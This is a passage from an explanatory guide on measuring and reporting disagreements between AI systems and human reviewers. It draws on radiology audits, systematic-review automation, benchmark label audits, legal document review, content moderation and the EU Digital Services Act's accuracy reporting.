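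The false alarm rate also depends on whether images or examinations are counted. The AI and the average radiologist both raised false alarms on about 17% of the images without a fracture. But an examination usually includes several images and counts as positive if any one of them does. By examination, the AI raised a false alarm on 43% of those without a fracture and the average radiologist on 24%. The AI's false alarms were spread over more fracture-free examinations, while the radiologists' tended to cluster in a few of them or occur in examinations with a real fracture elsewhere.

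The AI was still useful even though it lost most disputes with a majority. When the radiologists reread the images at least eight weeks later with the AI's marks visible, their average accuracy per examination rose from 83.4% to 90.7%. The average radiologist changed the verdict on 50 images, 37 of them to match the AI, and 31 of those 37 changes were improvements. Nobody reread the images without the AI, so practice or a second look may account for part of the gain.

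These results shouldn't be applied to children in general. The developers had not trained the tool specifically for fragile bones, and in an earlier study of 478 children it had a sensitivity of 93.6%, compared with 80.4% per image here.

Fractures were common in that study, and the researchers used every image from one clinic. Pettet, West and colleagues (2024), in *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software*, instead drew a random sample from the routine work of Medica, a British company whose radiologists read scans for hospitals remotely. The software, qER, looks for bleeding in and around the brain. From 27,432 urgent head scans, the researchers obtained a sample of 1,315, and one of 30 experienced radiologists audited each:

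| | Auditor: bleeding | Auditor: no bleeding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Software: bleeding** | 96 | 69 | 165 |
| **Software: no bleeding** | 16 | 1,134 | 1,150 |
| **Total** | 112 | 1,203 | 1,315 |

All 85 disagreements count as errors by the software, because the auditor's reading was the standard. Pettet and colleagues follow the FDA's advice and report a positive percent agreement of 85.7% instead of a sensitivity. The patient had moved during 21 of the 69 scans with false alarms, and in another 29 the software had mistaken a tumour or calcium deposit for blood. Nine of the 16 misses involved bleeding around the surface of the brain, and the auditors called eight of those small or tiny.

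The auditors first read each scan on its own, then saw the original radiologist's report and the software's output before giving their rating. An auditor who had overlooked a faint bleed could correct the mistake if the software had marked it, but had nothing to alert them if the software and the original radiologist had also missed it, so the true number of misses may be higher than 16. Several of the researchers work for Qure.ai, which makes the software.

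The audit did not compare the automated reviewer's mistakes with those of the original radiologists, so it doesn't show which made more. Auditors who disagreed with an original report raised it through Medica's usual procedure, but the study didn't analyse those cases. It therefore can't show how many of the 69 false alarms the radiologists had avoided, or whether they had caught the 16 bleeds.

### Data for systematic reviews

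otto-SR is a system of language models that screens studies for systematic reviews, extracts their data and assesses their risk of bias. Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, compared it with graduate-level researchers on two of these tasks. In screening 32,357 citations, otto-SR's sensitivity was 96.7% and the researchers' was 81.7%, with specificities of 97.9% and 98.1%. In extracting data from 495 studies, otto-SR was right on 93.1% of data points and the researchers on 79.7%.

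The data extraction and screening comparisons used different standards. For data extraction, blinded adjudicators checked and corrected the published reviews' data. For screening, the reviews' own final decisions were treated as correct, so otto-SR was marked wrong for finding any relevant study that a review had wrongly rejected.

The work also suggests that published reviews leave out relevant studies. Cao and colleagues ran otto-SR on 146,276 citations to reproduce and update 12 reviews from Cochrane, which produces reviews of medical evidence, and two people checked every discrepancy. otto-SR found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews, and wrongly excluded a median of zero per review. With the new data, two reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost it. However, the original reviews may not have missed all 50 additional studies, because some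 may have appeared after the original searches.

The count of 114 also leaves out any relevant studies that both sides rejected. If one in 10,000 of the citations were such a study, there would be about 15. otto-SR's developers ran the evaluation themselves, and it is hard for anyone else to repeat because, according to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, the system had not been released publicly as of 2026.

Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, found a much smaller difference in six reviews that were already under way. Versions of Claude extracted the data and a person verified it, while other people extracted the same data without AI. Blinded adjudicators assessed the results, and accuracy was 91.0% for the AI-assisted process and 89.0% for people alone. Most of the contrast with otto-SR comes from the human scores,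 since people working alone scored about nine points higher than in Cao and colleagues' study, while the processes that used AI differed by only about two.

Gartlehner and colleagues' figures also show that some disagreements involved no error. The two processes disagreed on 22.8% of 9,341 data elements, but their error rates were 9.0% and 11.0%, so at most 20.0% of the elements contained an error. On at least 2.8% of the elements, or about 260, the processes disagreed and the adjudicators accepted both answers.

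### The audits compared

| Audit | Cases reviewed | Who decided | Result | Main weakness | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 problems that o3 kept failing | At least six engineers per problem | 59% flawed | Other 362 problems not reviewed | A minimum number of flawed problems |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 286 tasks flagged by a filter | AI agents with a researcher, and five engineers per task | 70% broken (agents), 87% (engineers) | 445 unflagged tasks not reviewed | A minimum number of broken tasks |
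| JudgeBench labels | 84 disputed items and 7 controls | One annotator, with an author for some items | JEV wrong in 80% of its disputes, GPT-6 in 21% | Few controls, one full human pass | A comparison of the two models |
| HaluEval labels | 36 disputed items and 6 controls | The same | JEV wrong in 17% of its disputes, GPT-6 in 9% | The same | A comparison of the two models |
| Fractures in children | All 336 images | Two senior radiologists | AI wrong in 88% of 86 disputes with a majority | One rare condition, 48 children | Error rates for the AI and the radiologists |
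| Bleeding in the brain | 1,315 random scans | One unblinded radiologist per scan | Software wrong in all 85 disputes, by definition | Original radiologists' errors left out | The software's agreement with auditors |
| otto-SR data extraction | 4,495 data points | Blinded adjudicators | otto-SR wrong on 6.9% of points, people on 20.3% | Developers tested their own system | Error rates, if adjudicators also checked undisputed data |

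Only the fracture study clearly supports an error rate for each reviewer, because its reference answers cover every image and came from radiologists who were not among the seven readers. The brain-scan audit could have done so too. Its random sample included agreements, and the auditors saw both the software's output and the original reports. Most of the missing evidence could therefore have been supplied by publishing the second set of disagreements and having a second, blinded auditor recheck some scans. OpenAI's audits can't even show whether the tests or the engineers who approved them are more reliable, because nobody checked the problems the engineers rejected in 2024.

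The base rate accounts for some of the variation in the results. Only 8.5% of the brain scans showed bleeding, and the software raised 69 false alarms and missed 16 bleeds. If half of the scans had shown bleeding and the software's error rates on scans with and without bleeding had stayed the same, it would have raised about 38 false alarms and missed about 94 bleeds. In the fracture study, 44% of the images contained a fracture, and 52 of the AI's 76 errors in disputes with the majority were misses. Someone who saw only the disputes might decide that one product flags too much and the other too little, when much of the difference comes from the base rates.

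The original verdicts also varied in quality. HaluEval's labels were judged wrong in most of their disagreements with each of the two models, and in TREC 2009, senior lawyers upheld 89% of the appeals against judgments by students and contract lawyers. Agreement among five specialist radiologists is much harder for a machine to improve on. The disagreements also change as machines get better. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 contradicted the label less than a third as often as JEV did, and most of the remaining disagreements were arguable.

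The direction of a disagreement often matters more than the overall disagreement rate. The auditors rejected 42% of the brain software's flags but 1.4% of its clearances. On HaluEval, both models' verdicts differed from 26 labels, and 23 of those labels wrongly marked a supported answer as unsupported. A platform that combined the two directions into one figure would lose information it needs to decide which disputes to send to a person.

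The way items were selected probably explains the largest differences. OpenAI looked at problems that a model kept failing, which favours finding faulty tests. Pauling and colleagues counted disputes in which at least five people opposed the AI, which favours finding AI mistakes. Guo chose images that every classifier failed, which favours finding wrong labels in ImageNet. A random sample of the remaining items would show how much difference the selection rule made. If engineers had reviewed 100 of the other 362 SWE-bench Verified problems and found no flaws, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 11 flawed problems among the 362. OpenAI could then have said that between 16% and 19% of the whole benchmark was flawed.

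## Reporting the result to decision-makers

The people who act on an investigation have usually not followed it. A manager at the platform may read only a single page before choosing whether to retrain the moderators, change the machine's cut-off or leave both alone. If that page gives a percentage without the counts, or leaves out how the investigator chose the cases, the manager can easily reach a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support.

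### What the report should contain

The report should begin with the four counts as they stood before anyone adjudicated a dispute. The FDA recommends putting the adjudicator's rulings in a separate table, with "N/A" for every group the adjudicator did not review. In its 220-patient example, the 211 patients on whom the two tests agreed all get N/A, so a reader can see that nobody checked them. The agency also recommends writing each result as both a fraction and a percentage, such as 490/500 (98.0%), and saying how many items the investigators planned to test, tested, analysed and left out. It wants separate results for each site and relevant subgroup, which for a platform might mean each language or queue.

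Two reporting standards cover most of the rest. STARD-AI applies to studies that measure a diagnostic AI system against a reference answer. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) reports that more than 240 people took part in the consensus process, which added or modified 18 items in an older checklist. *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* covers who labelled the data and how experienced they were, whether those setting the reference answers could see the machine's results, and how the researchers handled indeterminate cases. In one study's completed copy, the entries for intended sample size and error analysis are blank, so readers can see those gaps even though the checklist didn't prevent them.

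The other standard, GRRAS, dates from 2011 and applies to studies of agreement between raters. Oster, Carney and colleagues (2013), in *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology*, list its 15 items, which include how many raters there were, what information they had, whether they worked independently and how uncertain the results are. They found the list useful but proposed adding an item on how the researchers settled the reference answer. Pittelkow, Mönch and colleagues (2026), in *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies*, describe plans for a new version. The literature review for it excludes data on automated systems, so anyone comparing a machine with a person will probably still need both checklists. Mese, Akinci D'Antonoli and Bluethgen (2026) provide another checklist, for language models in medicine, in *Reporting checklist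 for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)*.

For a dispute between a machine and a person, the essential contents are:

| What to include | What a reader might wrongly conclude without it |
|---|---|
| The original four counts | The reviewers agreed more often than they did |
| How the investigator chose the cases | The error rate among those cases applies to every item |
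| Who adjudicated and what they could see | The rulings were independent of both reviewers |
| Errors by cause | One remedy would prevent all of them |
| Separate counts of arguable and undecided cases | Every dispute was somebody's mistake |
| Intervals | A difference due to chance is real |
| What nobody checked | There were no errors there |

### A percentage of the wrong total

OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because its o3 model kept failing them, and found that 82 were flawed. That is 59.4% of the audited problems and at least 16% of the benchmark. The true share could be higher, because the audit didn't cover the rest. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* instead reported that at least 59.4% of the whole benchmark is flawed.

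OpenAI's announcement explained that the audit covered a 27.6% subset that models often failed, but it left readers to work out the number of flawed problems (82) and their share of the whole benchmark. A sentence such as "82 of the 138 problems that o3 kept failing are flawed, so at least 16% of the benchmark is flawed, and nobody audited the other 362" would have been harder to misquote.

### Missing cells in a table

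Lawyers who use predictive coding label some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and software trained on those labels scores the rest. In a 2020 article, Robert Keeling and three co-authors argued that lawyers should still review what the software selects. They reported that this second step raised *precision*, the share of selected documents that are relevant, from 80.69% to 96.4%. Their table left out the counts needed to check this increase.

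Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *Reaffirming the Superiority of Human Attorneys in Legal Document Review*, reconstructed the missing counts. The software had selected all 1,602 documents in the sample. Lawyers kept 1,384 and rejected 218, and experts judged 57 of the rejected documents relevant. If 80.69% of the whole sample was relevant, it contained 1,293 relevant documents, and the lawyers had kept 1,236 of them. Precision after their review was therefore 1,236 out of 1,384, or about 89%.

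Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues (2021), in *Humans Against the Machines*, admitted that they had miscalculated and published the full table:

| | Experts: relevant | Experts: not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lawyers kept** | 1,190 | 194 | 1,384 |
| **Lawyers rejected** | 57 | 161 | 218 |
| **Total** | 1,247 | 355 | 1,602 |

Precision was 86.0% after the lawyers' review and 77.8% before it, so the critics' figure of 89% was also too high. That error apparently arose because the 80.69% came from a different sample, and it shows that even a careful reconstruction can't replace the counts.

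Keeling and colleagues don't explain how the mistake happened, but they may have assumed that every document selected by both the software and the lawyers was relevant. That assumption gives a precision of (1,384 + 161) / 1,602, or 96.44%, which is exactly the precision implied by the 15.75-point gain they originally reported. If so, they made the same assumption that discrepant resolution makes, and it hid 194 shared false alarms.

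Keeling and colleagues maintain that their conclusion stands because human review did improve precision. The gain of about eight points is roughly half of what they first reported, but too large to be due to chance in this sample. Grossman and Cormack object that the lawyers also threw out relevant documents, and that one case without confidence intervals can't establish that people are superior. According to the full table, the lawyers removed 161 irrelevant documents and 57 relevant ones, or 2.8 irrelevant documents for each relevant one. The side handing over the documents may welcome that trade because it worries about disclosing confidential material, but the side receiving them may not.

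### Turning error counts into a decision

The same kind of trade decides which reviewer the platform should prefer. In the running example with 2 shared misses, the reviewers made these errors on the 10,000 posts:

| | Misses | False alarms | All errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 10 | 294 | 304 | 97.0% |
| Person | 40 | 49 | 89 | 99.1% |

The human reviewer is clearly more accurate overall. But overall accuracy gives a missed threat the same weight as a wrongly removed joke, and few platforms would consider those errors equally bad.

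Choosing the machine over the person means 30 fewer misses and 245 more false alarms. The two choices are equally good if one miss is as bad as 245/30, or about 8.2, false alarms. If a miss is worse than that, the machine is the better choice, even though it makes more than three times as many errors.

As with the gap in accuracy, shared errors cancel out, so the investigator can calculate the break-even point from the disputed posts alone.

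The break-even point depends on the base rate. With the same two reviewers, it would be about 0.4 false alarms per miss if 30% of posts were threats, and about 33 if only 0.5% were. It is also uncertain, because it is based on a difference of only 30 threats. For future batches of similar posts, the 95% interval runs from about 5.5 to 15. A manager who considers a miss as bad as 20 false alarms therefore has a clear reason to prefer the machine, but one who considers it as bad as 10 does not, because 10 is inside the interval.

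The investigator can't decide how much worse a missed threat is than a wrongly removed post, because that is a judgement about harm. One way to get a number is to ask the manager how many harmless posts the platform would remove to catch one more threat. The answer will vary with the task. The law firm Debevoise & Plimpton contrasts a suspicious mole, which a doctor can easily shave off and test, with a suspicious mammogram, where a biopsy is more invasive, painful and expensive. A single number can also be too crude. If the machine's ten misses are all explicit death threats and the person's forty are mostly vague insults, the investigator should count the two kinds separately.

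### A completed report

Suppose now that the adjudicators can't settle 40 of the 387 disputes. In 28 of them part of the conversation is missing, and the other 12 are arguable. The platform has decided that a missed threat is as bad as 20 wrongly removed posts. The report could begin with the original counts and the rulings:

| Machine | Person | Posts | Reviewed | Threat | Harmless | Arguable | Undecided |
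|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 153 | 51 | 51 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| yes | no | 331 | 331 | 33 | 268 | 9 | 21 |
| no | yes | 56 | 56 | 7 | 39 | 3 | 7 |
| no | no | 9,460 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **10,000** | **1,438** | **91** | **1,307** | **12** | **28** |

The rest of the page would explain them:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Should the platform remove posts that only one reviewer flags? |
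| Posts | 10,000 English-language posts from one week. The machine and one moderator judged each post separately, with the same text and rule. |
| Selection | All 387 disputes, and random samples of 51 posts that both flagged and 1,000 that both cleared |
| Adjudicators | Three senior moderators from another team. They read the available conversation and did not know who had given which verdict. They were right on all 40 seeded posts, so their error rate could still be as high as 7%. |
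| Person's 33 known misses | 24 slips, which the moderator caught in a blind repeat review; 6 posts in slang that colleagues also missed; 3 threats in a part of the thread that the screen hid |
| Machine's 268 known false alarms | 170 figurative uses of words such as "kill"; 60 quotations from songs or films; 38 verdicts that changed when the machine ran again |
| Other known errors | 7 misses by the machine and 39 false alarms by the person, with causes not yet investigated |
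| Overall accuracy | The person's is higher by 1.6 to 2.4 percentage points, depending on the 40 unsettled posts. |
| Sensitivity | Machine 80–97%, person 64–84%. These ranges allow for the unsettled posts and for up to 28 threats that both missed. |
| Recommendation | Remove posts that either reviewer flags. Even if every unsettled post is harmless, this removes about 9 harmless posts for each threat that only the machine flagged, and 7 for each that only the person flagged. Both are well below 20. |
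| Not checked | 102 posts that both flagged, 8,460 that both cleared, and posts in other languages |

The recommendation is firmer than a choice between the two reviewers would be. The break-even point between the machine and the person in this batch could be anywhere from 4 to 16 false alarms per miss, depending on how the 40 unsettled posts turn out. Looking at each kind of dispute separately avoids most of that uncertainty. Even with every unsettled post counted as harmless, the 95% intervals for similar posts in future extend to about 13 harmless posts per threat among those that only the machine flags and 15 among those that only the person flags. Both limits are below the 20 false alarms at which the platform values a miss. If it had valued a miss at 10, the recommendation would have had to be presented as provisional.

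### What to do while a dispute is unsettled

A post stays up or comes down while the investigation continues, so the platform needs a rule for disputes that nobody has settled yet. It can follow the person, follow the machine, or take whichever verdict is more cautious. With the true counts from the running example, these rules have the following results:

| Rule | Threats left up | Harmless posts removed | Cheapest if a miss is as bad as |
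|---|---|---|---|
| Remove only if both flag | 48 | 1 | Fewer than 6 false alarms |
| Follow the person | 40 | 49 | 6 to 7.7 false alarms |
| Follow the machine | 10 | 294 | Never |
| Remove if either flags | 2 | 342 | More than 7.7 false alarms |

Following the machine is never the best rule, although it can be better than following the person. Posts that only the person flagged include 6 harmless ones for each threat, and posts that only the machine flagged include 7.7. A platform willing to act on the machine's lone flags should therefore be even more willing to act on the person's. The order could be different with other reviewers, so the platform has to do the calculation with its own counts.

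"Cautious" also means different things in different settings. In cancer screening it usually means further tests. On a platform it could mean removing a post for fear of violence or leaving it up for fear of censorship. The platform could reduce this conflict by choosing an action it can easily undo, such as hiding a disputed post until a second moderator has read it. At a minute per post, reading all 387 would take about six and a half hours.

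Debevoise & Plimpton suggest when each of several arrangements makes sense. When delay is harmful and the action is easy to undo, a machine can act first and a person can reverse it, as when a bank blocks a suspicious card payment. The machine can overrule the person when the person may be impaired, for instance if a truck driver has fallen asleep. Acting whenever either reviewer raises a flag suits cases such as the mole, where a miss is much worse than a false alarm and the two reviewers make different mistakes.

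Choosing a winner is the wrong aim for some disputes. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) imagine a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. An AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while an experienced doctor recommends monitoring without treatment. Medical guidelines don't settle the question, and the patient is worried about bleeding because of past experience with these drugs. Pozzi and colleagues argue that both the doctor and the system may be wrong or partly right, and that the disagreement can itself be valuable because, for example, it might prompt the doctor to ask the patient more about that experience. There is less room for this when the question is whether a post breaks a rule, but disagreement over an arguable post can also show that the rule needs revision.

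Whatever rule the platform chooses, it should record the dispute as unsettled. If it follows the human reviewer for now and logs each result as the final decision, anyone who later measures the machine against those decisions will count every unsettled dispute as a machine error, although nobody established who was right.

### Whether the law should favour the human verdict

The law firm Debevoise & Plimpton considers rules on automated decisions flawed to the extent that they imply that the person is right whenever person and machine disagree. It cites the EU's data protection law, the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal, and a non-binding US blueprint for AI rights, all of which call for some human involvement in or oversight of automated decisions. The firm argues that always letting the person prevail would in some settings cause more errors, less efficiency and greater legal liability.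 It also notes that some decisions have no observable right answer. If a bank rejects a loan application, for example, nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid.

The objection is right about accuracy. In the running example, presuming that the person is right would be wrong on 86 of the 387 disputes, including 38 threats that the machine caught. But a rule that lets a person intervene can simply settle who has the authority to decide and who must answer for the decision, without assuming that people are usually right.

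Pozzi and colleagues give reasons for keeping that authority with people, though they don't think clinicians should always overrule the machine. A doctor has to be able to explain to the patient why a treatment was chosen, which is difficult after deferring to a system whose reasoning is hidden. Doctors can also learn things from talking with patients that the system's categories don't capture. And if doctors are expected to defer, they may come to rely on the system too much. These arguments are stronger for a doctor treating one patient than for a moderator with 15 seconds per post, who can't explain much to anyone and may never speak to the poster.

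A person can keep the final decision without being presumed right. Debevoise & Plimpton describe such an arrangement for mammograms, similar to the alerts in the German screening programme. If a radiologist clears a scan that the machine rated as probably cancerous, the radiologist or a colleague looks again, but may still overrule the machine. A law could require this second look and a record of each disagreement, while leaving who was wrong to be decided on the evidence.

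### What the EU requires platforms to publish

The EU's Digital Services Act requires providers to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation tools, as quoted in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. Most providers report at least once a year, and the largest platforms and search engines at least every six months, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. Micro and small enterprises are generally exempt.

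The Act doesn't define accuracy. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, pointed out that it also doesn't specify which data to measure accuracy on or what counts as the truth. They also noted that the share of correct decisions is an unsuitable measure when violations are rare. In the running example, the machine's accuracy is 97%, but a machine that never flagged anything would score 98%.

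*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets a standard reporting template. Providers must report accuracy, precision and recall (also called sensitivity) for automatically removed content, with separate figures for each type of moderation system, and describe how they calculated them. The largest platforms must also break the accuracy indicators down by official EU language. Platforms published the first reports in this format in February 2026.

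For the machine in the running example, the three figures would be 97% accuracy, 39% precision and 95% recall. The low precision means that most of the machine's flags are false alarms. The figures depend heavily on the choice of reference answer. If the platform treated its moderators' verdicts as the truth, it would report 32% precision and 73% recall for the same machine. Measuring recall also requires a sample of the posts that the machine left up, because the removed posts contain none of its misses.

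The template also includes the number of user complaints that led a platform to reverse a decision. Those numbers can't supply the missing information, because people choose which decisions to complain about, much as the teams in TREC 2009 chose which verdicts to appeal.

Accuracy figures for human reviewers are optional, so a platform could publish the machine's precision of 39% without mentioning that its moderators miss a fifth of all threats. Readers would see only the machine's error rate and might well assume that the moderators were reliable.

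*Counting without accountability?* (2025), an analysis by the Berlin research institute HIIG, found a problem like the one in Keeling's original table. Facebook's 2024 reports listed official orders to act on illegal content by country in one table and by type of content in another, so readers could not work out how many orders about terrorism came from Italy. HIIG expected the new template to make reports easier to compare, but warned that platforms might provide only the minimum it requires.

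The instructions for the accuracy figures don't require the underlying counts or confidence intervals, but they allow up to 5,000 characters for describing the method. That is enough to report the four counts, the selection rule, the adjudicators and what they could see, and the posts that nobody checked.
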